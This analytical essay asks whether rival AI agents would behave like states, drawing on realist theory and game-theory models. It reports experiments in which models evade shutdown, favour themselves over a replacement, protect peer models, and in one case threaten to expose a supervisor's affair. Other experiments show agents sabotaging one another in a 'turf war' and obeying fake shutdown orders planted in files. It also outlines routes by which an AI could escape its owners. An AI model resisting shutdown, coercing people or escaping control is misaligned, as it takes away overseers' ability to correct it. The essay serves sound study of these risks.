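# Would competing AI systems behave like rival states? Security dilemmas, balancing, resource races and collusion

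## Realist theories of rivalry between states

Companies in several countries now build AI agents, systems that pursue a task over many steps by taking actions. Suppose three very capable agents are running at the same time, one built by an American company, one by its main competitor and one by a Chinese laboratory. Each runs its maker's servers, handles much of its money and guards its network, and each could seriously damage the other two. None can be sure what the others will do. They might leave one another alone, or they might race for computing power. Two of them might join forces against the strongest. They might also have more in common with each other than with the people who oversee them.

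The best-known theories of rivalry between states come from realism, a tradition that puts the struggle for power at the centre of politics. *The Foundations of Political Realism* (Poulshock, 2019) traces the tradition to the Greek historian Thucydides, almost 2,500 years ago. Hans Morgenthau, who brought realism into the academic study of international politics in the 1940s, attributed the struggle to a human urge to dominate others. An AI system may have no such urge, so this explanation is hard to apply to AI. Structural realism might apply better. Its leading theorists, Kenneth Waltz in 1979 and John Mearsheimer in 2001, argued that states compete because of their situation, whatever their characters. If that is right, actors with modest aims can still become rivals, and it may not matter much whether they are states or AI systems.

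### Anarchy and self-help

In realist theory, anarchy is a system of actors with no authority above them that can enforce agreements or protect them. States in anarchy still trade, sign treaties and often go decades without a war, so the word does not mean disorder. But unlike a shopkeeper cheated by a supplier, a state whose neighbour breaks a treaty has no court that can make the neighbour comply. Each state must therefore protect itself, which realists call self-help.

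Self-help can push a state to expand even when its leaders would rather not. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gives the example of Japan before the Second World War. Japan could not supply its industry from its own territory and had no assurance that imports would continue in wartime, which was part of the reason it expanded into China and Southeast Asia. If an international authority could have guaranteed access to these supplies, Japan would not have had this motive for conquest.

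Jervis uses the Stag Hunt, a story from Rousseau, to explain the underlying trap. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they will catch a stag and eat well, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, he gets the rabbit and the rest go hungry. Every hunter prefers the stag, so their aims don't conflict. Yet a hunter who suspects that someone else will leave has reason to leave first, and voicing the suspicion makes the others more likely to go. For states, the best outcome is that everyone disarms, the second best is to stay armed while the others disarm, the third is an arms race, and the worst is to disarm while the others stay armed. Unlike the hunters, states also have to worry about who will govern their neighbours next, because a government that sincerely wants peace today cannot bind its successors.

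### The security dilemma

*Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (Herz, 1950) named the security dilemma, a situation in which what one actor does to protect itself makes others less safe, so that they respond and all end up worse off. Groups that live side by side with no higher authority must worry about attack, so they acquire power to feel safer. Their neighbours then feel less safe and prepare for the worst, which gives the first group fresh reason to worry, and the cycle repeats.

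Inside a country, people can usually protect themselves without threatening others. Jervis gives the example of putting bars on one's windows, which alarms nobody except burglars. But the fleet Britain needed to keep its shipping lanes open was also large enough to raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies. When Germany began to build a powerful navy before the First World War, the British objected that it could only be an offensive weapon. The Foreign Secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain any closer to Berlin. Jervis agrees that the German navy was a weapon against Britain, but argues that the British fleet had already put Germany's trade and colonies at risk, whether or not Britain intended it to.

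According to Jervis, the severity of the security dilemma depends most on how much an actor stands to lose if it trusts another that then cheats. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea and had stable politics at home, so it could wait until an aggressor's intentions were clear. Austria had strong neighbors and a fragile domestic order. If it had waited that long, it might have been too late to respond, so it intervened early in other states' affairs.

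### The offence-defence balance

The relative ease of attack and defence also matters. Jervis splits this offence-defence balance into two parts, which have different effects.

One part is how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar that a rival spends on forces that could attack it. To use invented numbers, if 60 cents is enough, a state that adds $100 million of arms provokes a response of $60 million. Even if the first state treats that response as a new threat, it needs only $36 million to offset it, and the build-up dies away. If offsetting a dollar of attacking force takes $1.20, the same exchange rises from $100 million to $120 million to $144 million, and it keeps growing unless something else stops it.

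The other part is whether, given the forces that already exist, it is better to strike first or wait to be attacked. Where striking first is better, a crisis becomes dangerous even between states that both want peace, because each knows that the other is making the same calculation.

The outbreak of the First World War shows how strongly states' behaviour depends on what they believe about the balance between offence and defence. Bismarck's wars had been quick, cheap and decisive, and most European decision makers expected the next one to be the same. In 1914 each side thought that whoever moved first could break up the other's mobilisation. They were wrong, since trenches and machine guns gave the defender an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argues that if they had known this, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of into enemy territory. The same governments felt no pressure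 to send their navies out at the start, because everyone understood that mines, submarines and coastal guns protected a fleet in harbour.

Jervis's second variable is whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. If they can, a state can make itself safer without frightening its neighbours. Otherwise, the neighbours have to guess whether it is arming to defend itself or to attack.

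### Polarity and balancing

A system's polarity is the number of great powers in it. A unipolar system has one, a bipolar system two and a multipolar system several. Herz was writing in a bipolar world, when the great powers were the United States and the Soviet Union. Mearsheimer (2025), in *War and International Politics*, holds that the unipolar period has ended and counts three great powers today, China, Russia and the United States. Realists disagree about which number is the most peaceful.

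A state that faces a stronger one can build up its own strength, which is called internal balancing, or form alliances, which is called external balancing. The European powers did both before 1914. Their defence budgets were high, and when one side raised its spending, the other soon followed. They also looked for allies in peacetime, because they had seen Napoleon III go to war with Prussia in 1870 wrongly expecting to have plenty of time to recruit Austria. If wars are likely to be short, states need to have allies beforehand, and a fluid system of several powers tends to harden into two camps.

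### How much power is enough

Realists mostly agree up to this point, but they disagree about how much power a state in anarchy should want. *Mearsheimer's World* (Snyder, 2002), a long review of Mearsheimer's book *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics*, compares the two positions.

Waltz is the leading defensive realist. On this view states first of all want to keep the position they have. Once a state has balanced against a dangerous opponent and is reasonably secure, it has no need of more, and a grab for more would provoke others to combine against it. Mearsheimer is an offensive realist, who thinks that states do best to gain as much power as they can. The argument starts from five assumptions:

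1. The system is anarchic.
2. Great powers have some capacity to attack one another.
3. No state can be certain of another's intentions.
4. Survival is every state's primary goal.
5. States act rationally.

From these assumptions, Mearsheimer concludes that great powers will fear each other and look for chances to gain at each other's expense. A state is safest as the hegemon, the only great power in its system. States don't settle for less because nobody can say how much power is enough, and a margin that suffices today may not suffice in twenty years. They are not reckless, since they expand when they stand to gain more than they would lose and wait when someone blocks them. Mearsheimer also thinks global hegemony is practically out of reach, except for a state that could devastate its rivals with nuclear weapons without fear of retaliation.

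Snyder argues that Waltz could accept nearly all of Mearsheimer's five assumptions and still reach different conclusions, because those assumptions do not by themselves lead to aggression. In his view, Mearsheimer also relies on an unstated sixth assumption, that great powers value security very highly compared with everything else they might want. If each gain in power adds less safety than the last and uses up money and goodwill that could go elsewhere, a sensible state stops early, as Waltz's states do. Mearsheimer's states keep seeking power, partly because strength makes the next gain easier. Snyder finds it ironic that two theorists who explain behaviour by the structure of the international system differ most over a trait of the states within it.

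I think this is the weakest part of offensive realism, and it matters for anyone applying the theory to a new kind of actor.

Whether an actor will be content or insatiable depends on both anarchy and how much the actor cares about its own safety.

Snyder also doubts whether the world Mearsheimer describes contains a security dilemma at all. A security dilemma arises when states that want only to keep what they have mistake each other for aggressors. If every great power really is looking for a chance to expand, their fear of each other is justified.

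Other critics dispute the premises. Slenzok (2025), in *What is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism?*, argues that three of the five (uncertainty about intentions, the primacy of survival and rationality) are either untenable or too weak to support the conclusion, depending on how one reads them. Poulshock, who is friendly to realism, concedes that some predictions of balance-of-power theory do not fit the evidence, and that the theory rests largely on the history of modern Europe. Mearsheimer maintains his position in *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy* (2026), where he reviews 226 years of great-power competition and calls it endemic to the modern system of states.

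### Wendt's objection

Both branches of structural realism depend on the inference that, because nobody will protect them, states must treat one another as threats. Wendt (1992), in *Anarchy is What States Make of it*, denies that this follows. He accepts that states today live in a competitive, self-help world, but argues that self-help is an institution, a stable set of identities and interests that states have taught one another through what they do, and that a different history could have produced a different one. For example, American military power means one thing to Canada and another to Cuba, although both are weak neighbours of the United States, and a count of weapons does not explain the difference.

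Wendt asks the reader to imagine a first meeting with an alien civilisation. If a thousand spaceships arrive and destroy New York, people will see the aliens as a threat. If a single ship arrives with what seems to be a message of peace, people will probably send a reassuring signal back, and each exchange will shape what the two sides expect of the next. A realist would reply that it is prudent to assume the worst, since a mistake could be fatal. Wendt answers that mistakes can be fatal in ordinary society too, and people there act on probabilities, which they learn from how others behave. Repeated encounters can lead to a competitive system, in which each side counts the other's gain as its own loss; an individualistic one, in which each looks after itself and is indifferent to how the others fare; or a cooperative one, in which all treat the security of each as a common responsibility.

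The strongest realist reply to Wendt, which he calls compelling, is that a single aggressive state, or predator, forces all the others to arm because anarchy offers them no protection. Wendt responds that the outcome depends on when the predator appears. States with a record of trust will defend themselves together and, if their defence is strong enough, defeat it, but states that already distrust each other will struggle to combine. Wendt also admits that a competitive system, once established, is hard to change.

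This doesn't make cooperation likely, but it leaves realism with a more modest claim, close to one Waltz made in 1959, that anarchy permits power politics but something else has to cause it.

### States with AI, and AI systems as actors

One claim about AI and rivalry is that states which use AI will compete over chips, weapons and the lead in research. Governments are then the actors who fear each other and arm, and AI has the role that German battleships once had. A separate claim is that AI systems will themselves compete as actors. One system would treat another as a threat, gather resources against it or look for allies, perhaps without either developer wanting this or knowing about it. *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (Hendrycks, 2025) also lists competition among AI systems separately from competition among developers and militaries.

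Evidence that states compete over AI is poor evidence that AI systems would compete with each other. Washington and Beijing could race just as hard if every AI system were an inert tool. Systems from rival countries might also get along, and two agents from the same company might come into conflict.

Whether AI systems would behave like rival states depends on the second claim, which requires extending the theory further. Realists already simplify when they describe a state, which is made up of many people and offices, as a single person with fears and interests. Describing software this way may be no worse. But Waltz grants in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* that a theory stops applying once the conditions it was built for have changed. Unlike a state, an AI system usually has a maker, an owner and an off switch, so it is not obvious that it operates under anarchy.

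## When AI systems would be under the same pressure as states

Hendrycks argues that AI systems could sometimes face the same pressure to seek power that structural realists see in world politics. He starts from what a realist has to assume about states, then asks when the same things would be true of AI systems. There are five conditions:

1. The system aims to preserve itself.
2. No higher authority protects it.
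3. Others can harm it, for example by hacking it.
4. It acts rationally and has long-term goals.
5. It is uncertain what other systems intend, and they cannot credibly promise to act peacefully.

These conditions closely match Mearsheimer's five assumptions about great powers. Hendrycks treats self-preservation and the lack of protection as the two main ones, and acknowledges that all five may not always hold at the same time.

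His main reason to expect self-preservation is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as survival and resources. A robot whose job is to make coffee can't do it once someone has switched it off, so it has a reason to disable its off switch even if it doesn't care about survival for its own sake. Selection could also make self-preservation common, if the agents that preserve themselves are the ones that last.

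A lack of protection is harder to find, because most AI systems run on somebody's servers in a country with laws. Hendrycks gives four cases:

- An AI system operates outside the control of any company or government. It might have no legal rights, and would have to look after its own security.
- An AI system takes part in crime. Like a crime syndicate, it cannot call the police without exposing itself.
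- The institutions around it fail. A competitor might destroy the company that runs it, or a pandemic or world war might leave nobody able to protect it. It might then break out of its servers and spread across the internet.
- It advises political leaders or helps to run a military. Hendrycks expects that it would then seek power for the same reasons that states do.

The military case is the weakest of these. An enemy threatens the state, which has no protector, but the AI system itself may be in no danger. If the system seeks power only because its job is to make the state secure, the state is the actor in anarchy and the system is one of its instruments. The other cases fit the theory better, but they mostly begin after people have lost control of an AI system or public order has broken down.

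### Why seeking power is often a bad plan

Even an agent that could use more power may do better without seeking it. Hendrycks points out that if power means the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals, it is almost a tautology that power is useful. But useful power may still not be worth the effort of getting it. A household robot that has to fetch a carton of milk quickly would be better equipped with more money and political influence, but acquiring them would take far too long. A driver who hates traffic could become president and have the Secret Service close the roads, but it is easier to avoid rush hour.

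Other agents may also retaliate. If they combine against anyone who seeks too much power, as states have often done, trying to dominate can leave an agent worse off. Greater intelligence doesn't necessarily solve this, since the other agents may be getting more intelligent too. An agent's values may also rule out the methods it would need to gain power. Shutting itself down can even serve an agent's goals in some cases. Hendrycks imagines an AI system that guards a database on its own server and detects an intruder. It can protect the data by turning off the server, especially if it expects its operators to understand why and restart it.

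The strength of these reasons depends on the job. They are strong in the milk example because the errand is short. An agent told to make as much money as possible over ten years would have time to make up for the effort and resources it put into acquiring power, though it would still risk retaliation.

### What survival means when there are copies

A company can restore an AI model from a backup, but nobody can restore a conquered state that way. The company can store the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds, in several data centres and run thousands of copies at once. If an attacker destroys one copy, the others keep running, and the only loss may be what that copy had learned since its last save.

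This should make the security dilemma milder. A system with a safe backup has less to lose if a rival cheats, so it can wait to see what the rival does, as Britain could in Jervis's account.

Backups have limits, though. A file in storage does nothing until someone provides a computer to run it. A backup also doesn't protect a system's goals if the developer retrains the system and deletes the old version. And a thief who copies the weights gets the entire system, a kind of loss that states don't face.

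In experiments, current models rarely refuse to stop. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted shutdown requests into records of agents at work and asked seven models to continue from there. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from a trusted operator. Across 63,000 tests, they failed to comply 0.8% of the time on software repairs, 3.6% on command-line tasks and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7% on the command-line tasks.

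When the models gave a reason, it was often that the task came first, that they had nearly finished, or that the request seemed suspicious. A wish to survive was not among the main reasons, although the stated reasons may not be the real cause. Doubt about who was asking clearly matters, because the rate for Anthropic's Fable 5 on command-line tasks rose from zero to 23% without the signature check. But that doubt can't be the whole explanation, because some models verified a request and carried on anyway.

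An earlier experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues found far higher rates. They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got past the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that this is weak evidence of a general tendency. Telling the models to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 2% or less for o3 and GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply. The behaviour therefore looks more like a result of conflicting instructions than like a state's fear of conquest.

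Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, had 23 models decide whether a slightly better system should replace an existing one. Each model decided once as the existing system and once as the candidate, with the same performance figures. The share of cases in which a model favoured itself in both roles ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4. A model that argued for whichever side it was assigned would produce the same pattern, so the figures may overstate any drive to survive. Still, the bias shrank when the researchers described the successor as a continuation of the model and grew when they described it as a competitor, so what a model treats as its own survival seems to depend partly on how people describe the situation.

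### Owners, courts and borders

Most AI systems in 2026 operate under a hierarchy. Companies own the systems' weights, and the hardware they run on belongs to firms that governments can regulate. A California law, SB 53, requires companies that build the most advanced AI to assess and mitigate the risk that a system will evade its developer's or user's control. If a rival hacks an AI system, the system's owner can restore it, call the police and sue, so the system does not have to build up an arsenal.

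However, a company protects an AI system because the system is useful, and may replace it next month, whereas police are supposed to protect citizens for their own sake. A system that did care about its own survival would often have more to fear from its owner than from another company's system. Structural realism would then predict resistance to the owner, perhaps with help from other AI systems in the same position, more readily than a struggle among the AI systems.

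A hierarchy also works only if its members can recognise a genuine order. Biyani and colleagues hid fake shutdown orders in files that agents read while working, and gave the agents no signature to check. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 fake orders, so a rival could have disabled it with a line of text. Qwen ignored all of the fake orders, but without a signature check it also failed to obey 47.5% of the genuine requests on the same set of tasks.

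An American company can take another American company to court, but no court has comparable authority over both the American and Chinese governments. Two AI systems can therefore each be protected by their own government while the governments themselves are in anarchy, with no authority above them. In that case, the older theory about states may already explain most of what happens.

### Harm, long-term goals and hidden intentions

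AI systems can be harmed. An attacker can hack or delete one, and cutting off its computing power stops it from running.

Long-term goals are less common. Many agents work on a task that ends, and they don't need to keep going afterward. In an Alignment Forum summary of experiments in four realistic settings, Elstner reports that agents almost never schemed to preserve themselves or acquire resources unless the researchers added instructions designed to encourage agency and goal-directedness. *SchemeArena* (2026) likewise found that an explicit long-term goal in a model's instructions was the main trigger for covert scheming. Models seldom form such goals on their own, but this isn't very reassuring because people have commercial reasons to supply them.

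AI systems could differ most from states in how easily their intentions can be checked. A developer can examine a model's internal workings and test identical copies in many situations, which no government can do with a rival leader. Hendrycks suggests that research on transparency might eventually let AI systems verify one another's intentions. At present, even the developer finds it hard to determine a model's intentions. In the software repairs that Biyani and colleagues studied, 52% of the noncompliant responses gave no justification. It is usually harder for a rival, because companies have good reasons to keep their most valuable weights secret.

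### Which unit is the actor

Realists can usually point to a state on a map, but it is often unclear where one AI actor ends and the next begins. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical household in 2030 that lets Claude fix a slow internet connection. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult models from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because some AI system in the chain has routed the household's traffic through a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents involved no longer exist. The paper asks how many AI actors the story contains.

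Their answer is to look for shared goals. Suppose Anna and Betty are identical twins, and Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does. If Betty cares only about herself, punishing Anna will not deter her. But if both twins are happy whenever either gets what she wants, they behave like a single agent, and punishing only one will not deter them either. Likewise, a thousand copies of a model may be a single actor if they share one goal, while two copies with conflicting goals are two actors.

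Realism's predictions can change depending on which units count as actors. Suppose that two American companies and a Chinese laboratory each run 1,000 copies of their own model. There are then 3,000 running copies, three models, three fleets and two states. The system is bipolar if the states are the actors, and multipolar if the copies, models or fleets are.

If each running copy of an AI system is a separate actor and cares about its own continuation, its closest rivals may be other copies that want time on the same servers. The servers' owner can settle that dispute, so the copies face little of the anarchy that states do. A copy that cares only about a goal it shares with the others has even less reason to compete, because they will keep pursuing that goal after it is gone.

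If the model is the actor, survival means somebody keeps using its weights. The most immediate threat is then the successor its developer is training. Realism would predict conflict within a company, which is far from the usual picture of rival states.

A developer's whole fleet of AI systems, together with the company that runs it, looks more like a state because it has money, servers and lasting interests, and can suffer a serious attack. Companies in the same country share courts and a police force, so the comparison works best between companies in different countries. If the states behind the fleets are the ones competing, the rivalry is ordinary international politics with a new technology.

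*The Pando Problem*, an essay on AI individuality, argues that the predictions of game theory depend on how one identifies the players. It gives the example of trying to fence against yourself with a toothpick in each hand. It is hard to have a real fight, because you know what both hands are about to do. AI systems with similar training might also coordinate without communicating, since each could use its own likely choice to predict what the others will do.

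*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that models sometimes act to protect another model from shutdown, even when nobody has asked them to. But loyalty to other AIs is a doubtful explanation, because a replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, found no significant difference between how much models protected another AI agent and how much they protected a human employee who might be fired.

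Arbel and colleagues want the law to create clearer units called "algorithmic corporations", which humans would own and AI systems would manage. Each corporation could hold property, including computing power, and could sue and be sued. Its AI managers would have a reason to share control only with systems that had the same goals, because other systems might spend the assets on their own projects. These corporations would resemble states more than running copies do, because they could last for decades and would have property to lose, but unlike states they could take their disputes to court.

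### The dispute over instrumental convergence

The coffee robot has a reason to avoid being switched off, but it doesn't follow that it would act on that reason or want power more generally. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims:

- **Goal Realization:** some things, such as power, would improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of goals.
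- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

Each claim is harder to establish than the one before. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An AI agent with several goals might likewise pass up power that would help with only some of them.

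Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to formalize the thesis mathematically in 2021. In a simplified version of their reasoning, with invented numbers, an agent can either shut down or stay on and settle in one of nine rooms. Nobody knows what it wants, so we can treat every ranking of the ten outcomes as equally likely. Shutdown comes first in 10% of the rankings, and the agent does better by staying on in the other 90%. Their theorems cover a broader class of decisions and show that, for most ways of shuffling the rewards, options that keep more possibilities open tend to be better.

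Thorstad (2024) objects in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that little follows from such theorems about the agents people will build. Developers do not pick goals at random. The theorems also often concern avoiding shutdown or preserving options, which is much less than seeking power over humanity. And they tend to model an agent clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to appreciate the reasons against doing so.

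The 2026 paper adds a counterexample called Dreamland, which gives the agent 90 more states where it could settle. In each of them it harmlessly counts sheep, and it can never return from Dreamland. Dreamland then contains 90 of the 100 outcomes, so by the same reasoning the agent will probably go there. If that reasoning holds, dangerous agents are easy to neutralise. If it fails because a sensible agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike, we can't infer much from the number of states about whether the agent would resist shutdown either.

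Thorstad concludes that none of the leading defences he examines establishes Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. The objection to counting is convincing, but his optimism about language models has weaker support. He asked GPT-4o, by then an old model, whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, and it refused. A model can give the right answer in conversation and still behave badly as an agent. Thorstad's own paper on shutdown describes an experiment in which Claude 4 threatened to reveal a fictional supervisor's affair unless he cancelled its shutdown.

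The best reply so far accepts part of the criticism. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) counts an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities over outcomes. Tarsney proves that, on three of the four precise versions of this idea he considers, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to pick the more powerful of two positions. So instrumental convergence has some truth to it, even without detailed assumptions about the environment.

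Yet many positions cannot be ranked in this way. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the other, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that hates one outcome (worth 0) and is happy with the others (worth 1) prefers to rule out the bad one, since this gives it an expected value of 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers to raise that outcome's chance, for an expected value of 1/2 instead of 1/3. Which position offers more useful power therefore depends on the agent's goals.

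The problem largely disappears when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome it chose. Most agents would want that power, unless they already expected to do very well or pursuing it meant giving up too much. Tarsney adds that if AI agents live in a complex multipolar world, where none can hope for such power and seeking it is risky, the thesis may be of relatively little use for predicting what they will do.

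Instrumental convergence is awkward to combine with structural realism because it predicts most when one system could dominate, while structural realism is mainly about several powers that can threaten one another. Among well-matched AI systems, the pressure to compete would have to come largely from the danger they pose to each other.

Thorstad's criticism is compatible with this kind of rivalry, because AI systems could compete without wanting to disempower humanity. He cites work by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow suggesting that, if we assume little about an agent's designers, we can expect the agent to preserve its options and current goals and to leave less of the future to chance. Such an agent resembles Waltz's states, which mainly want to keep what they have.

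One agent can also gain power without another losing it. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all willing to accept any topping that one of them suggests, so each has complete power over the pizza. Power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and will not defer to one another.

### How far the conditions hold in 2026

| Condition | Does it hold now? | What would make it hold? |
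|---|---|---|
| The system aims to preserve itself | Weakly. Models usually stop when asked, and copying makes it unclear what they would be preserving | A lasting identity and goals that depend on its continued operation |
| No authority protects it | Rarely within a country, although its owner may also be its main threat. Between countries, the governments behind it have no common authority | Escape from its owner's control, involvement in crime, or a collapse of public order |
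| Others can harm it | Yes, through hacking, deletion or loss of computing power. Backups reduce the damage | It already holds, and would be more serious if a rival could reach every backup |
| It is rational and has long-term goals | Sometimes, mostly when people supply the goals | Open-ended assignments that last for months or years |
| It is uncertain about others' intentions | Yes. Inspection is difficult for developers and harder still for rivals | It already holds, and would weaken if rivals could inspect one another reliably |

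## How fear between AI systems can escalate without hostile aims

Two AI systems that would rather leave each other alone can still fight if each doubts the other enough. A version of the Stag Hunt shows how much doubt that takes. Suppose each system must either hold back or attack, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives invented payoffs for one system, where higher is better, and the other's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed.

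| | Rival holds back | Rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| System holds back | 4 | 0 |
| System attacks | 3 | 2 |

Suppose two AI systems each choose whether to attack or hold back. Each gets 4 if both hold back and 2 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Both do best when both hold back, so neither has a motive for conquest. But if p is the probability that the rival will hold back, then holding back is worth 4p on average, and attacking is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding back is at least as good only if p is at least 2/3. A system that puts p at 60% should attack, for an expected 2.6 instead of 2.4, even though it wants peace. A rival that learns of this estimate has to expect an attack and should attack too, since it would then get 2 instead of 0.

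Better defences reduce how confident a system must be in its rival's restraint before it holds back too. If backups and secure servers raise the victim's payoff from 0 to 1, holding back is worth 1 + 3p, and the threshold falls to 50%. The system that was 60% confident now holds back, although neither its goals nor its opinion of its rival has changed. More rewarding attacks raise the threshold. If the victim's payoff is 0 again and striking a restrained rival yields 3.5 instead of 3, the threshold rises to 80%.

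This calculation treats the rival's choice as independent of the system's own, but two copies of one model may tend to choose alike. If they were certain to match, the only possible results would be 4 and 2, so both should hold back. Yet similar agents can also betray each other at the same time. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which betraying the other player always brings a higher reward in any single round. The agents could talk to one another and all settled on the same strategy, but then they all betrayed each other at once and ruined their rewards.

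### How a few aggressors can frighten everyone

A system might distrust its rival simply because a few systems are aggressive and it can't tell which ones. *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) models how far this distrust can spread. Each of two players knows how strongly factors such as damage, expense or moral reluctance deter it from attacking, but not how strongly they deter the other.

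As an example of the model with invented numbers, suppose each player's cost of attacking is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. A player gains 1 by attacking a peaceful rival and loses 12 if it stays peaceful and its rival attacks. The 10% of players whose cost is below 1 will attack whatever they expect the other to do.

A player whose cost of attacking is 2 would leave a peaceful rival alone, because attacking would cost more than it gained. But if it holds back, it has a 10% chance of losing 12, an expected loss of 1.2. If it attacks, it loses 2 and has a 90% chance of gaining 1, an expected loss of 1.1. So it attacks, as does every player with a cost below 2.1, which is 21% of players. Fear of this larger group leads players with higher costs to attack too. The share rises to 33%, 46%, 61%, 77%, 95% and finally 100%, although 90% of the players would have preferred peace.

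If the loss from being attacked is 8 instead of 12, the same chain of reasoning stops when a third of players attack. The most reluctant players then have more to lose by attacking than by being caught off guard, and their restraint reassures some of the others.

The model gives a precise form to the realist reply to Wendt that a single predator forces everyone else to arm. In the model, even a small chance that a predator exists can be enough to make the others arm, whether or not there is one.

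Talking can almost prevent this kind of escalation, which is surprising because an aggressor has every reason to claim to be peaceful. Baliga and Sjöström's solution depends on players who are wary but not predatory. They care most about knowing what the other side will do, so they are willing to send a tough message, "Hawk", that makes the other's response predictable. The most peaceful players and the true aggressors both send "Dove". If both players send Hawk, neither attacks, because each has learned that the other is not a true aggressor. If the messages differ, both attack. If both send Dove, the peaceful players hold back and accept a small risk that they are facing an aggressor.

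The wary players have now identified themselves, so fear no longer spreads through them to the peaceful ones. If true aggressors are rare enough, both players will almost certainly say Dove and keep the peace. Baliga and Sjöström (2004) had reached the same result in *Arms Races and Negotiations* for the decision whether to buy new weapons.

AI agents can exchange messages quickly and easily, which is mildly encouraging, but the messages reduce fear only if both sides interpret them in the same unusual way. Baliga and Sjöström also find that a third party can use messages to increase fear. For example, a hacker might send two AI systems false warnings about each other.

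### Jervis's four worlds

How dangerous this fear becomes depends on what the systems can do to each other. Jervis describes four possible worlds, defined by whether offence or defence has the advantage and whether others can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Preparations look alike | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful actors arm and strike like aggressors | A security dilemma, but all sides may be able to feel safe at once |
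| Preparations look different | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible. Others get some warning | Doubly stable |

Europe before the First World War came close to the doubly dangerous world, where attacking is easier than defending and the same armies can do both, at least in the minds of its leaders. Jervis thinks most of history belongs in a less dangerous category, because armies can do both but attacking is usually harder than defending.

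Preparing to retaliate can look different from preparing to destroy the other side's ability to retaliate. Nuclear missiles on submarines can destroy cities in retaliation, but they are of little use for finding and sinking the other side's submarines, which takes separate equipment. If both sides care only about being able to retaliate, each can build more of these missiles without making the other side's missiles less safe.

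Cyber capabilities are harder to separate into offensive and defensive. In *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) argue that most AI capabilities serve both attack and defence, and that attack is often easier because exploiting one weakness takes less coordination than protecting everything. Anthropic's researchers used 45 agents running Claude Mythos Preview to search 15 open-source projects for security flaws. The agents found 266 flaws, and knowing about them would help a defender fix the software or an attacker break into it.

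A comparison in the same work suggests why defenders might struggle. A separate group of agents, which worked independently and searched only assigned parts of the code, found 21 flaws, only 12 of which were among the 266 found by the larger group. A defender that had fixed all 266 would still have been open to the other nine, which a rival could find with about a quarter of the computation. However, the larger group could search anywhere, and about half of the flaws it found were outside the assigned parts, so a defender that concentrated on the assigned parts might have missed fewer.

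Rivals can still tell some defensive uses from offensive ones. A system that reports a flaw to the people who maintain the software gives up a way to attack everyone who uses it. A rival could take that as better evidence of peaceful aims than a promise, although it could not be sure the system had reported every flaw.

Extra copies of an AI system can be defensive, offensive or both. A backup in storage can't attack anyone, but it can give an attacker less to fear from retaliation, much as a bulletproof vest protects a criminal in Jervis's example. A rival without safe backups may therefore feel less secure, so backups are most reassuring when both sides have them. Extra running copies are more worrying because they can search software for flaws, and an outsider may not know whether they are searching their own software or a rival's.

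Extra computing power is weak evidence of its owner's aims, because the same chips can serve customers, look for flaws in the owner's software or prepare an attack. Jervis observes that new transport links alarmed states more when they had no commercial value, since their only use was military. A data centre, though, almost always has a commercial use. A very large build-up is some evidence of ambition, but it could also come from fear.

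AI systems therefore seem closer to the top row of the table. Many unfixed software flaws put them on the left, and fixing those flaws faster than rivals can exploit them would move the systems towards the right.

### Anthropic's conflict experiment

On 13 August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which AI agents fought over a piece of software. In each run, three copies of the same Claude model had to translate a Python program, each into a different programming language (Rust, Go or TypeScript). Each copy worked on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer, and the program was on a fourth. Nobody told the agents about one another. The researchers ran the experiment 120 times for each model and watched each run for four hours.

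The agents soon noticed that something was interfering with their work. All the models quickly assumed the interference was deliberate and began to sabotage the others while protecting their own changes. Anthropic calls this a "turf war" and says it arose consistently, but gives no exact rate.

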